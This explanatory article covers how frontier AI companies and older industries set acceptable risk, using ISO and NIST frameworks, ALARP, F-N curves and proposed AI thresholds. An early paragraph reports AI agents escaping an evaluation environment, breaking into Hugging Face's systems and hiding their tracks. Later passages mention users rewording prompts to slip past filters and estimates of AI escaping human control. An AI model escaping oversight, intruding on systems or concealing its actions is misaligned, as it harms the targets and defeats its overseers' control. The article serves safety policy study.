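# Risk management in AI development: how acceptable risk is set and how companies govern it

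## What a risk management process is and why AI companies have one

Risk management is the work an organisation does to find out what harm its activities could cause, estimate how likely and serious it is, and keep it below a level the organisation has decided to accept. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear operators have done this for decades. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier AI, began publishing their own risk management processes in 2023.

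Each time an AI company finishes training a model, it has to decide whether to release it. The model may help a great many people with their work or their health, but it may also help someone break into a hospital's computers or grow a dangerous virus, and no test can completely rule that out. If the company releases the model, it accepts some chance of disaster on behalf of people who had no say, whether or not anyone has written down a figure for that chance. Under a risk management process, the company states beforehand how much risk it will accept, then checks the model against that limit.

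AI systems can cause harm during testing as well as after release. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK House of Commons Library, describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation. Once online, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to hide their tracks. Rough also notes that people in the field still disagree about what the risks of AI are and how likely they are, so companies have to make decisions about risk without an expert consensus.

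### Hazard, risk and what remains

Most of the vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a manual for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. For example, a model's ability to explain how to grow a virus is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on who can use the model, whether any of them seriously tries to grow the virus with its help, and how well health authorities respond.

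A statement of risk needs both probability and severity. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model poses two hazards. Its bad medical advice has a one-in-ten chance each year of killing one person, and its knowledge of virology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of contributing to an epidemic that kills 100,000. The first hazard is 100,000 times more likely and the second would kill 100,000 times more people, so considering only one of these numbers would make one hazard look far worse than the other. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.1 expected deaths a year for both. But few people would treat them as the same problem, and a company that reported only expected deaths would hide the difference.

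Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. If the inherent risk of the epidemic were one in a million a year and a filter on virology questions cut that chance tenfold, the residual risk would be one in ten million a year, with the severity unchanged. Other safeguards reduce severity, for instance by helping doctors spot an outbreak early. Residual risk is rarely zero, and *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that it falls directly on users and affected communities.

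ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society". A safe product in this sense still carries some risk. They advise writers to avoid the word "safe" where they can, and to prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". AI companies still use the term "safety frameworks".

### The cycle

The standard process is a loop. Guide 51 and ISO 31000, which gives guidelines for organisations of any kind (ISO, 2018), contain much the same steps under slightly different names.

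| Step | What it takes in | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | The system's purpose, its likely users, legal duties, the views of those it affects | A scope, a limit on acceptable risk, and a way to measure against it |
| Identifying risks | The scope, past incidents, expert opinion, attempts to misuse the model | A risk register: hazards, the events they could lead to, existing safeguards, consequences |
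| Analysing risks | The register, test results, evidence on how well safeguards work | An estimate of probability and severity for each risk, with its uncertainty |
| Comparing with the criteria | The estimates and the limit | A decision to proceed, reduce the risk, study it further or stop |
| Reducing risks | The risks that exceed the limit | A changed model or changed conditions of use, and a residual risk to estimate afresh |
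| Monitoring and repeating | Incidents, new uses, new test results | Corrections to any earlier step, including the limit |

The limit comes first because a company that has already seen its test results can set the limit just above the risk they show. ISO asks organisations to specify at the start how much risk they may take, how they will measure likelihood and consequences, and how they will account for combinations of risks. It also asks them to keep these criteria under review. Reviewing them is sensible, but a company can revise a limit because the evidence changed or because the limit was inconvenient. Suppose the company in the example sets its limit for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people at a chance of one in five million a year.

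Risk identification has to cover both intended use and what Guide 51 calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use the supplier did not intend but could readily predict from human behaviour. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards. It found that the policies tend to name a fixed set of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, while the standards describe a procedure for finding dangers. A fixed list is quicker to work with and easier to test against, but companies that rely on one don't estimate the risks it omits, so they can't check those risks against a limit.

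Analysis and comparison are easy to confuse because the word "evaluation" is used for both. AI researchers use it for a test of what a model can do, which belongs to the analysis step. In the standards, "risk evaluation" is the later step of comparing an estimated risk with the criteria. The confusion matters because someone still has to work out what a model's high score on a virology exam implies about the probability of an epidemic. Ziosi and colleagues found that the company policies often left this link unclear.

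In the example, the inherent risk of one in a million is above the limit, so the company adds its filter. The residual risk of one in ten million is below the limit, so the company may release the model. As Guide 51 recommends, the company compares the risk with the limit twice, first to see whether the model needs safeguards and then to see whether the safeguards are enough. Ziosi and colleagues found that Microsoft's policy separates these two steps but few others do.

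For the reduction step, ISO/IEC rank the options. The designer should remove the hazard from the product if possible, add guards if removing it is not reasonable, and rely on instructions to the user last. They reason that built-in protection tends to stay effective, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. For a language model, the rough equivalents would be leaving dangerous material out of the training data, filtering the answers, and publishing a usage policy.

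The filter in the example is a guard, and people sometimes find ways around guards. Suppose that some months after release, users discover a way of wording questions that gets half of the dangerous requests past the filter. If the risk rises in proportion, it is now one in two million, and the company is over its limit again. Without monitoring, the company would still believe the old figure. The limit can also change, because ISO/IEC call for reviewing the tolerable level of risk when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable.

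### Whose risk the process manages

ISO 31000 and Guide 51 share a cycle but define risk differently. ISO 31000, formally titled *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, the effect can be good or bad, and the stated purpose of risk management is to create and protect value. Under Guide 51, risk always involves harm, and society's values set the tolerable level.

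A company can follow ISO 31000 carefully and still leave the public exposed. A firm worth $10 billion might have a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 million, because they can lose no more than the firm is worth. A safeguard that removed the danger for $30 million a year would therefore be worth buying for society but not for the owners. ISO 31000 widens this gap between the owners' interests and society's, because its list of responses includes not only removing a risk or making it less likely, but also sharing it through insurance, retaining it "by informed decision", and increasing it to pursue an opportunity. Insurance protects the firm's finances and may compensate victims, but it does not by itself prevent an injury. A rival's earlier launch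 also counts as a risk, since it threatens the firm's objectives, and the obvious remedy is to spend less time on testing.

Under ISO 31000, organisations should still take account of their obligations and stakeholders' views, and a company is free to make public safety one of its objectives. If it does so in earnest, the problem largely goes away, but the choice is left to the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by taking the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 and the priorities from Guide 51. It also replaces ISO 31000's term "risk treatment" with "risk mitigation", to exclude responses such as transferring or accepting a risk, which do not themselves reduce harm. This is the right approach for a technology whose worst accidents would mostly hurt outsiders. It still leaves a large gap, because Guide 51 bases acceptable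 risk on society's values without giving a figure or a method for finding one.

AI-specific guidance does not fill the gap either. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, is a companion to ISO 31000. According to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, users should apply the two together and identify risks by considering AI-related objectives and sources of risk. The European edition from ISO/IEC (2024) keeps the same steps and maps them onto the life cycle of an AI system. In the United States, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It counts harm to individuals, communities and the planet as well as to organisations, which brings it closer to Guide 51, but NIST expressly declines to prescribe a risk tolerance. Its strongest advice is that where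 catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until someone can manage those risks sufficiently.

Some of this may change, because ISO is preparing a new edition of ISO 31000. The catalogue entry for that edition, *Risk management*, lists a committee draft in January 2026. The ISO committee in charge also has a group working on societal risk management.

### Why frontier AI strains the process

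Guide 51 starts from what a product is for and who will use it. A maker of electric drills can state both, but the developer of a frontier model can't. The same model drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about chemistry, and other companies adapt it and build it into products its developer has never seen. NIST observes that developers often have no information about how people may use their systems. Ziosi and colleagues add in their 2026 paper that standards separate the producer of a system from its provider and its user, while frontier AI blurs these roles, so some risks can end up with no one responsible for them.

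There are also few accident records to work from. An aviation engineer can estimate a crash rate by dividing the number of crashes by the number of flights. No comparable data exists for AI-assisted epidemics, so a company has to base its estimate on tests, expert judgement and reasoning about how an attack would unfold. NIST notes that being unable to measure a risk does not make it either low or high, which is easy to forget under commercial pressure.

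AI systems are also developed differently. Engineers specify what a drill does before they build it, whereas AI developers train a model and then test it to learn what it can do. The results vary with the wording of the request and the tools the model can use, so a model may do badly because the test was weak. Google's policy, for example, calls for testers to give the model extra software, known as scaffolding, so that the test is closer to what outsiders will eventually build with the model. Anthropic and Microsoft use a quick check that triggers a deeper one if it finds warning signs, an approach that Ziosi and colleagues rarely saw in general standards.

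ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the current ISO 31000 dates from February 2018, before general-purpose models were on the market. AI companies can change their own policies in weeks, which is useful for improving rules but also lets them loosen rules just as quickly.

### From the first policies to Seoul

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The British government hosted an AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November and, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the AI testing organisation METR, covered three early policies. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved insufficient, and stated an intention to explore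 outside or board oversight.

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which turned the practice of a few firms into a general promise. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, closely follows the risk management cycle. Signatories promise to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to continue with a model only if they judge that residual risk would stay below them. In the extreme, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They agreed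 to publish a framework covering these commitments by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The commitments are voluntary and set no numerical limit on risk. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. It can define them by estimated risk or by model capabilities, which are easier to test. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

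This led to the frontier safety frameworks. By December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had assessed those of twelve developers, and legislators had begun to use the frameworks as a point of reference. The frameworks include things the older standards lack, such as channels for reporting incidents and provision for outside testers, but they are weaker on the basics. The five that Ziosi and colleagues examined in 2025 usually did not define risk explicitly, and their thresholds tended to describe a catastrophe to avoid, often without giving a probability.

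## How other industries decide how much risk is acceptable

Guide 51 leaves the tolerable level of risk to the values of society, which someone must then turn into a number. Regulators of aircraft and of nuclear and chemical plants have done this for about half a century, using a few methods with different criteria for what makes a risk acceptable. Most regulators combine these methods.

### Risks people already accept

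In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, proposed using accident statistics to infer how much risk society accepts. If people go on driving, flying and mining coal at a given death rate, Starr reasoned, they have in effect accepted that rate in return for the benefits. Economists call this approach revealed preference. Starr compared the death rates of several activities with their monetary benefits and found some apparent regularities, which Otway and Cohen summarise in *Revealed Preferences* (1975). The public seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

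A regulator who trusted the cube law could use it to calculate a risk limit for a new technology from its expected benefit. Otway and Cohen checked the law by fitting curves to Starr's own data. They found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would therefore justify roughly 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and 64 times for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve had only three usable points, and their positions could change greatly depending on how the benefit was estimated. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen concluded that such a simple mathematical law was unlikely to exist.

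Better data would not have fully fixed the method, because accident records show what risks people ran but not whether they knew about them or had any alternative. In 1978 a team of psychologists instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how much risk would be acceptable. The members generally thought current risks were too high. The risks they perceived bore little relation to the benefits, but the levels they called acceptable rose with the benefits. Starr was probably right that people accept more risk for a larger benefit, but current risk levels are a poor measure of how much they accept. This survey is a weak basis for setting a limit too, since 76 members of one organisation don't represent a whole country.

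### Comparison with everyday risks

A regulator can also limit a new risk to a small fraction of the risks people already face. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, the chance that someone living near a nuclear plant dies promptly from a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of their chance of dying in all other accidents. Americans had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. A second goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to a thousandth of the existing risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the commission uses these goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new safety requirements.

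Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also compares added risk with the risk people already face. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the annual chance of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, at about 1 in 100. An extra risk of one in a million is tiny by comparison.

This comparison is easy to explain and needs no estimate of benefits. But it applies to one source of danger at a time, and a thousand sources that each added a thousandth would double the total. It also uses everyday risk as the standard without showing that this level of risk is acceptable. If a country's roads became more dangerous, the same rule would permit more dangerous nuclear plants.

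### At least as good as what exists

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe as the equivalent system already in service. Because the rule compares overall safety, a driverless metro could have more accidents at the doors than the old trains if a reduction in collisions made up for them. Nobody has to decide in the abstract how much risk is acceptable, because the limit is the risk passengers already face on the old system.

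The best-known limit in aviation has a similar origin. Koessler and colleagues report that, for US aircraft, the probability of failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Certification engineers derived this figure from accident records. Older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. The engineers assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures this serious and divided that rate equally among them, giving each a limit of one in a billion per hour. The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the total chance of a crash.

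GAMAB works only if a comparable system exists, and the new system may inherit the faults of the old one. It also limits only the rate of accidents, so if air traffic grew tenfold and aircraft stayed equally safe, there would be ten times as many crashes. AI companies face the same problem of choosing a comparison when they measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline.

### The value of a statistical life

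Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of the harm it prevents, so it needs a monetary value for preventing a death. Economists estimate this value from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is £2 million. The figure reflects the value of small changes in risk across a large group, not the value of any particular person's life. A regulator could then approve only measures that cost less than £2 million for each death they prevent.

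The main attraction of setting a value per life is consistency. If every department used the same value, money would move to where it saved the most people. In *Risk Within Reason*, the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue that society overreacts to some risks and virtually ignores others. They think unlikely but vivid dangers and the hard-to-measure risks of new technologies get too much attention, while driving and diet get too little.

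HSE objects that cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on risk. Large enough profits could justify almost any danger from a factory to its neighbours, even if the neighbours received none of the money. The calculation also gives implausible results for large risks. At £2 million per statistical life, a one-in-two chance of death is valued at £1 million, but few people would take that risk for that sum.

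### As low as reasonably practicable

HSE avoids this objection by first setting a ceiling. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers, except in fairly unusual groups. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the ceiling is 1 in 10,000. HSE considers a yearly risk below 1 in 1 million broadly acceptable for either group and would not usually press for further reductions. Between those levels, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

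HSE calls these figures guidelines, and most industries were well below the ceiling when it published them. In construction, for example, the death rate in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000 a year. In practice, therefore, the ALARP duty in the middle band usually determines how far companies must reduce risk.

The legal test comes from a 1949 English case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The court held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Under ALARP, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, a company must adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. It may therefore have to spend more than the benefit is worth, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not require. In HSE's two extreme examples, it would obviously be disproportionate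 to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

Most decisions fall between those two. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chemical plant has a 1-in-20,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 local residents. Each resident's risk is half the ceiling for the public, so the plant may operate if the risk is ALARP. An automatic shut-off system costing £400,000 would lower the annual chance to 1 in 100,000 for the plant's remaining 25 years.

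- The yearly chance of an explosion falls by 4 in 100,000.
- Over 25 years, with 50 lives at stake, that prevents 0.00004 × 50 × 25 = 0.05 expected deaths.
- At £2 million per death, the benefit is £100,000.

The system costs four times its benefit, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the company can refuse to buy it only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE sets no fixed multiple for this, but allows a larger one when the initial risk is larger. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) reports that the working multiple in the nuclear industry has been ten at the upper safety level and one at the lower. By that guide, the company should buy the system, because the residents' risk is close to the ceiling. If the system cost £2 million, twenty times the benefit, the company could refuse.

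Once the system is in place, an inspector might suggest a backup, also costing £400,000, that would halve the remaining risk. The backup would prevent about 0.006 deaths over 25 years, a benefit valued at £12,500, so it would cost 32 times its benefit. The company could decline to install it, even though the residents' risk would still be ten times the broadly acceptable level.

Companies often don't need this calculation, because inspectors can compare their precautions with recognised good practice. If a new technology has no recognised good practice of its own, HSE expects companies to follow existing good practice where it applies and then weigh any further measures from first principles, with a formal cost-benefit analysis if the stakes are high.

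Critics say regulators and companies have taken ALARP too far. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, compares it to a ratchet that pushes risks ever lower. The British nuclear regulator converted the one-in-a-million level into a radiation dose, using the standard assumption that each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to the chance of fatal cancer. The result is a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a plant. A passenger on a transatlantic flight receives about 0.08 millisieverts, and the average person in Britain receives 2.7 a year. The taskforce also found that the courts have been inconsistent, and quoted a Supreme Court judge who called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the law.

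Both Britain and the United States are now revising their rules. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) keeps HSE's framework and the legal dose limits, but promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in law and to have an expert panel clarify the bands for nuclear power by June. The risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September, Wangmo reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has gone further and proposed dropping its own version, "as low as reasonably achievable", after 50 years. Emily Caffrey, a radiation physicist quoted in Brumfiel's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), thought the principle was a fair idea but that in practice it forced companies to take ever stricter measures. In *Is workplace health safe in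 2026*, the British Safety Council worries more about safety measures being too lax, and points out that the British nuclear regulator's draft strategy mentions safety only five times.

The critics' best examples concern doses far below what people receive from natural sources. A firm lower limit, below which companies could stop reducing doses, would deal with most of them. These examples are not evidence that companies would keep reducing larger risks if they had no duty to.

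### Limits for accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people could die at once. If everyone on Earth faced a one-in-a-million risk of death each year from some technology, that could mean about 8,000 separate deaths a year, or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies together. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and by HSE's bands it would be at the edge of broadly acceptable.

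Regulators therefore set a separate limit for accidents with many victims, which they draw on an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents killing N or more people happen. HSE fixed one point on the limit: it considers an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial installations put the surrounding population at risk. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

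To extend the limit to other numbers of deaths, regulators can use the formula

F(N) = C / N^a

F(N) is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents killing N or more people. The constant C sets the overall strictness, and the exponent a sets how fast the limit tightens as accidents get larger. An accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare if a = 1, and a hundred times as rare if a = 2. Fitting the formula to HSE's point gives C = 0.01 for a = 1 and C = 0.5 for a = 2.

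| Deaths (N or more) | Limit if a = 1 | Limit if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 200 million (five in a billion) |

The two limits are equal at 50 deaths and differ 200-fold at 10,000. If a plant's risks lie exactly on the line with exponent a = 1, accidents killing 50 to 500 people account for about 0.023 expected deaths a year, and so do accidents killing 500 to 5,000. With a = 2, the smaller accidents account for 0.018 and the larger ones for only 0.0018, so the higher exponent allows much less risk from the largest accidents.

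Accident records can't show which exponent is right. A plant with a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of killing 100 people and a plant with a 1-in-2-million yearly chance of killing 10,000 each cause 0.005 expected deaths a year. Both are within the limit if the exponent a is 1, but if a is 2, the first only just meets the limit and the second exceeds it by a factor of 100.

Someone who thinks a death matters equally however many others die with it has a good reason to choose a = 1. With a higher exponent, money goes to preventing one rare disaster when it might have saved more people from ordinary accidents. But a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community, so 10,000 deaths at once may do more damage than 10,000 deaths spread over a country and a decade. This argument for a higher exponent gets stronger as the number of deaths approaches the point where a society could not recover.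 Dutch guidance for hazardous sites has used a = 2. On a British chart from IGEM, the gas engineers' professional body, an accident killing 12 people is tolerable about once in 1,000 years, which is close to a = 1. The chart has "no specific provenance", according to a note under it.

HSE warns that its limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit risks such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The limit is also less strict in practice than it looks. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites, records a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks. The limit also applies to each site separately, so if a country had 100 sites exactly at the limit, the chance of such an accident somewhere would be about 1 in 50 a year.

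### What made the limits usable, and what AI lacks

Testing can't directly show that an aircraft design meets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. If an aircraft has three independent systems for the same job, and each fails about once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

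The calculation needs failure data, which airlines and manufacturers have collected over many years of flying. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of expert discussions at the AI Action Summit, points out that AI developers have few such records and that their systems keep changing. A good record for one model may therefore be weak evidence that its successor is safe.

The engineers also analyse systems with clear boundaries. An aircraft has a defined job and a known number of seats. HSE applies its 50-death limit to a single industrial activity, such as one company's chemical works or a pipeline, and can count the people nearby. A general-purpose model has no defined job or easily counted group of people it could harm. Its developer also can't easily assume that failures are independent, because every copy of the model shares the same flaws. A prompt that gets past the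 safeguards in one copy will probably work in the others, and some users are actively searching for such prompts, a problem engineers don't face with valves and engines.

Finally, in other industries, someone other than the operator sets the limit and can enforce it. If a nuclear plant's risk exceeds the basic safety levels set by Britain's nuclear regulator, the regulator will consider shutting it down. Under the Seoul commitments, AI companies choose their own thresholds, so they judge risks from which they expect to profit. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set these thresholds.

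Several proposals for AI borrow from these industries anyway, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Participants in the OECD discussions replied that nuclear power was also novel when people began to discuss limits for it. This argument is only partly convincing, because the British regulator had three decades of operating experience to draw on. Britain started building commercial reactors in the 1950s, and HSE published its framework in 1988, after a public inquiry into a new plant at Sizewell. Even so, severe reactor accidents were rare, so engineers had to estimate their probability from models of how one failure leads to another. AI developers are in a similar position but have much weaker data on each step.

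The older industries are most useful as guides to decisions that can't be made from data alone, such as whether to impose a ceiling on risk regardless of benefits, how much extra to spend on safety, and which exponent to use for large disasters. People can make these decisions before anyone has a reliable estimate of the risk. A limit can also settle some decisions when the estimates are poor. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1 million a year. If expert estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, they differ tenfold, but all of them are at least 100 times the limit. If they range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 billion, some are above the limit and others below it, so the limit can't settle the decision until someone narrows the range.

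## Setting an acceptable level of societal risk for AI

In their 2024 paper on frontier AI, Koessler and colleagues give a template for a risk threshold in which the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A company that releases a model might, for example, accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. They also explain what a threshold has to specify and how a company or regulator could choose the number.

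### What the limit has to specify

Whoever writes the limit has to decide which harms count. Deaths are relatively easy to measure, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with deaths and developing measures for harms such as discrimination and social disruption. A limit can also apply to an event that comes before the harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The probability of that event is usually easier to estimate than the probability of deaths, but it is harder to decide how often society should tolerate the event, because the group might kill nobody or a million people.

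A risk limit can be higher when it covers more routes to harm. US regulators used to limit three dangers of a rocket launch separately (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), at 30 in a million each. In 2016 they switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the sum of the old limits, 90 in a million.

The limit must also specify the severity of the events it covers. A single limit on events that kill 1,000 or more people doesn't restrict events that kill 900, so regulators usually set several limits, each pairing a severity with a maximum probability, as on an F-N curve.

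A risk limit must also specify the period it covers. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year. A year would suit a company's business cycle, but a limit on harm within 12 months of release would miss much of the danger, because developing a biological weapon can take several years. A company can avoid this by counting the risk that each release creates, whenever the harm occurs.

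Choosing the geographic area that a risk limit covers is simpler. One US safety goal covers people within a mile of a nuclear plant and another covers people within 50 miles, but an AI model can contribute to harm anywhere, so its limit probably has to cover the whole world.

Causation is harder. At a minimum, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model. That test alone would include a vast number of remote effects, so the limit might cover only direct ones. Harm to users and harm caused by malicious users would then count, but harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI would not.

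Finally, the limit can apply to total risk or to the increase that a model causes. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase. They would express that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A limit that settles all these points might read as follows, with an invented number: "The models we release in any one year may add no more than 5 in a million to the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people and would not have happened without those models. This limit covers attacks anywhere in the world and at any later date."

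### What determines the number

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Many use one in a million a year for the risk to one individual, but they don't agree on a limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of such an accident ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. British limits for transporting dangerous substances treat 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. For Swiss fixed installations and tunnels, the corresponding levels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. An AI company could therefore choose almost any figure in a 100,000-fold range and describe it as normal practice.

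Copying a risk limit from another industry may not work for AI, because no other industry's benefits may be comparable. The alternative is to derive a limit from costs and benefits, which means deciding how much benefit outweighs a given harm, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain.

Shipping regulators have tried to account for benefits by using a ratio of benefits to deaths. They calculated the ratio for aviation, which has good data and an excellent safety record, using company revenues to estimate benefits, and then applied it to ships. To illustrate with invented figures, if airlines earn $5 billion for each death, a shipping line with annual revenue of $50 million could impose 0.01 expected deaths a year, and an AI company with annual revenue of $50 billion could impose ten. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue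 leaves out many of the benefits of AI, such as basic scientific advances. The method also allows a company to endanger more people simply because it charges higher prices.

If the acceptable level of risk depends directly on the cost of safeguards, it rises as safety gets more expensive. Many industries avoid this by setting a maximum level of risk regardless of cost, and requiring that risks below it be reduced to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

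Because risk estimates are uncertain, a limit may allow a model that is too dangerous or block one that is safe enough. Suppose society would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of some disaster, but estimates could be ten times too low. A working limit of 1 in 100,000 would guard against that error, but it would also block a model whose risk was correctly estimated at 1 in 50,000, which society would have accepted. The right margin depends on which mistake is worse, and Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

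### Proposed limits and published estimates

Few people have proposed numbers for an acceptable level of AI risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed one for human extinction. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes Russell's reasoning that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In testimony from December 2025, covered in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that people would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year.

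Neither derivation is exact. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* puts the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million, ten times higher than the figure used in the meltdown derivation. The step from meltdown to extinction is also lenient. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill eight million times as many, yet Russell's limit is only 10 to 100 times stricter. The comparison with asteroids is weak for a different reason, which is that nobody chose to accept the risk from asteroids. Still, these objections suggest that if one in 100 million is wrong, it is too high.

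The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent. Physicists considered beforehand whether the explosion might set off a runaway fusion reaction. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He puts it at 90% for highly advanced AI, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. Compton's figure shows what one scientist accepted for a single test, which is weak evidence of what the public would have accepted.

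For less extreme harm, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The example is meant to show how to combine a described scenario with a numerical probability, and the paper doesn't derive the 10%. This would be a loose limit in practice, because it would allow about one such attack a decade, and it doesn't distinguish a damaged substation from a national blackout.

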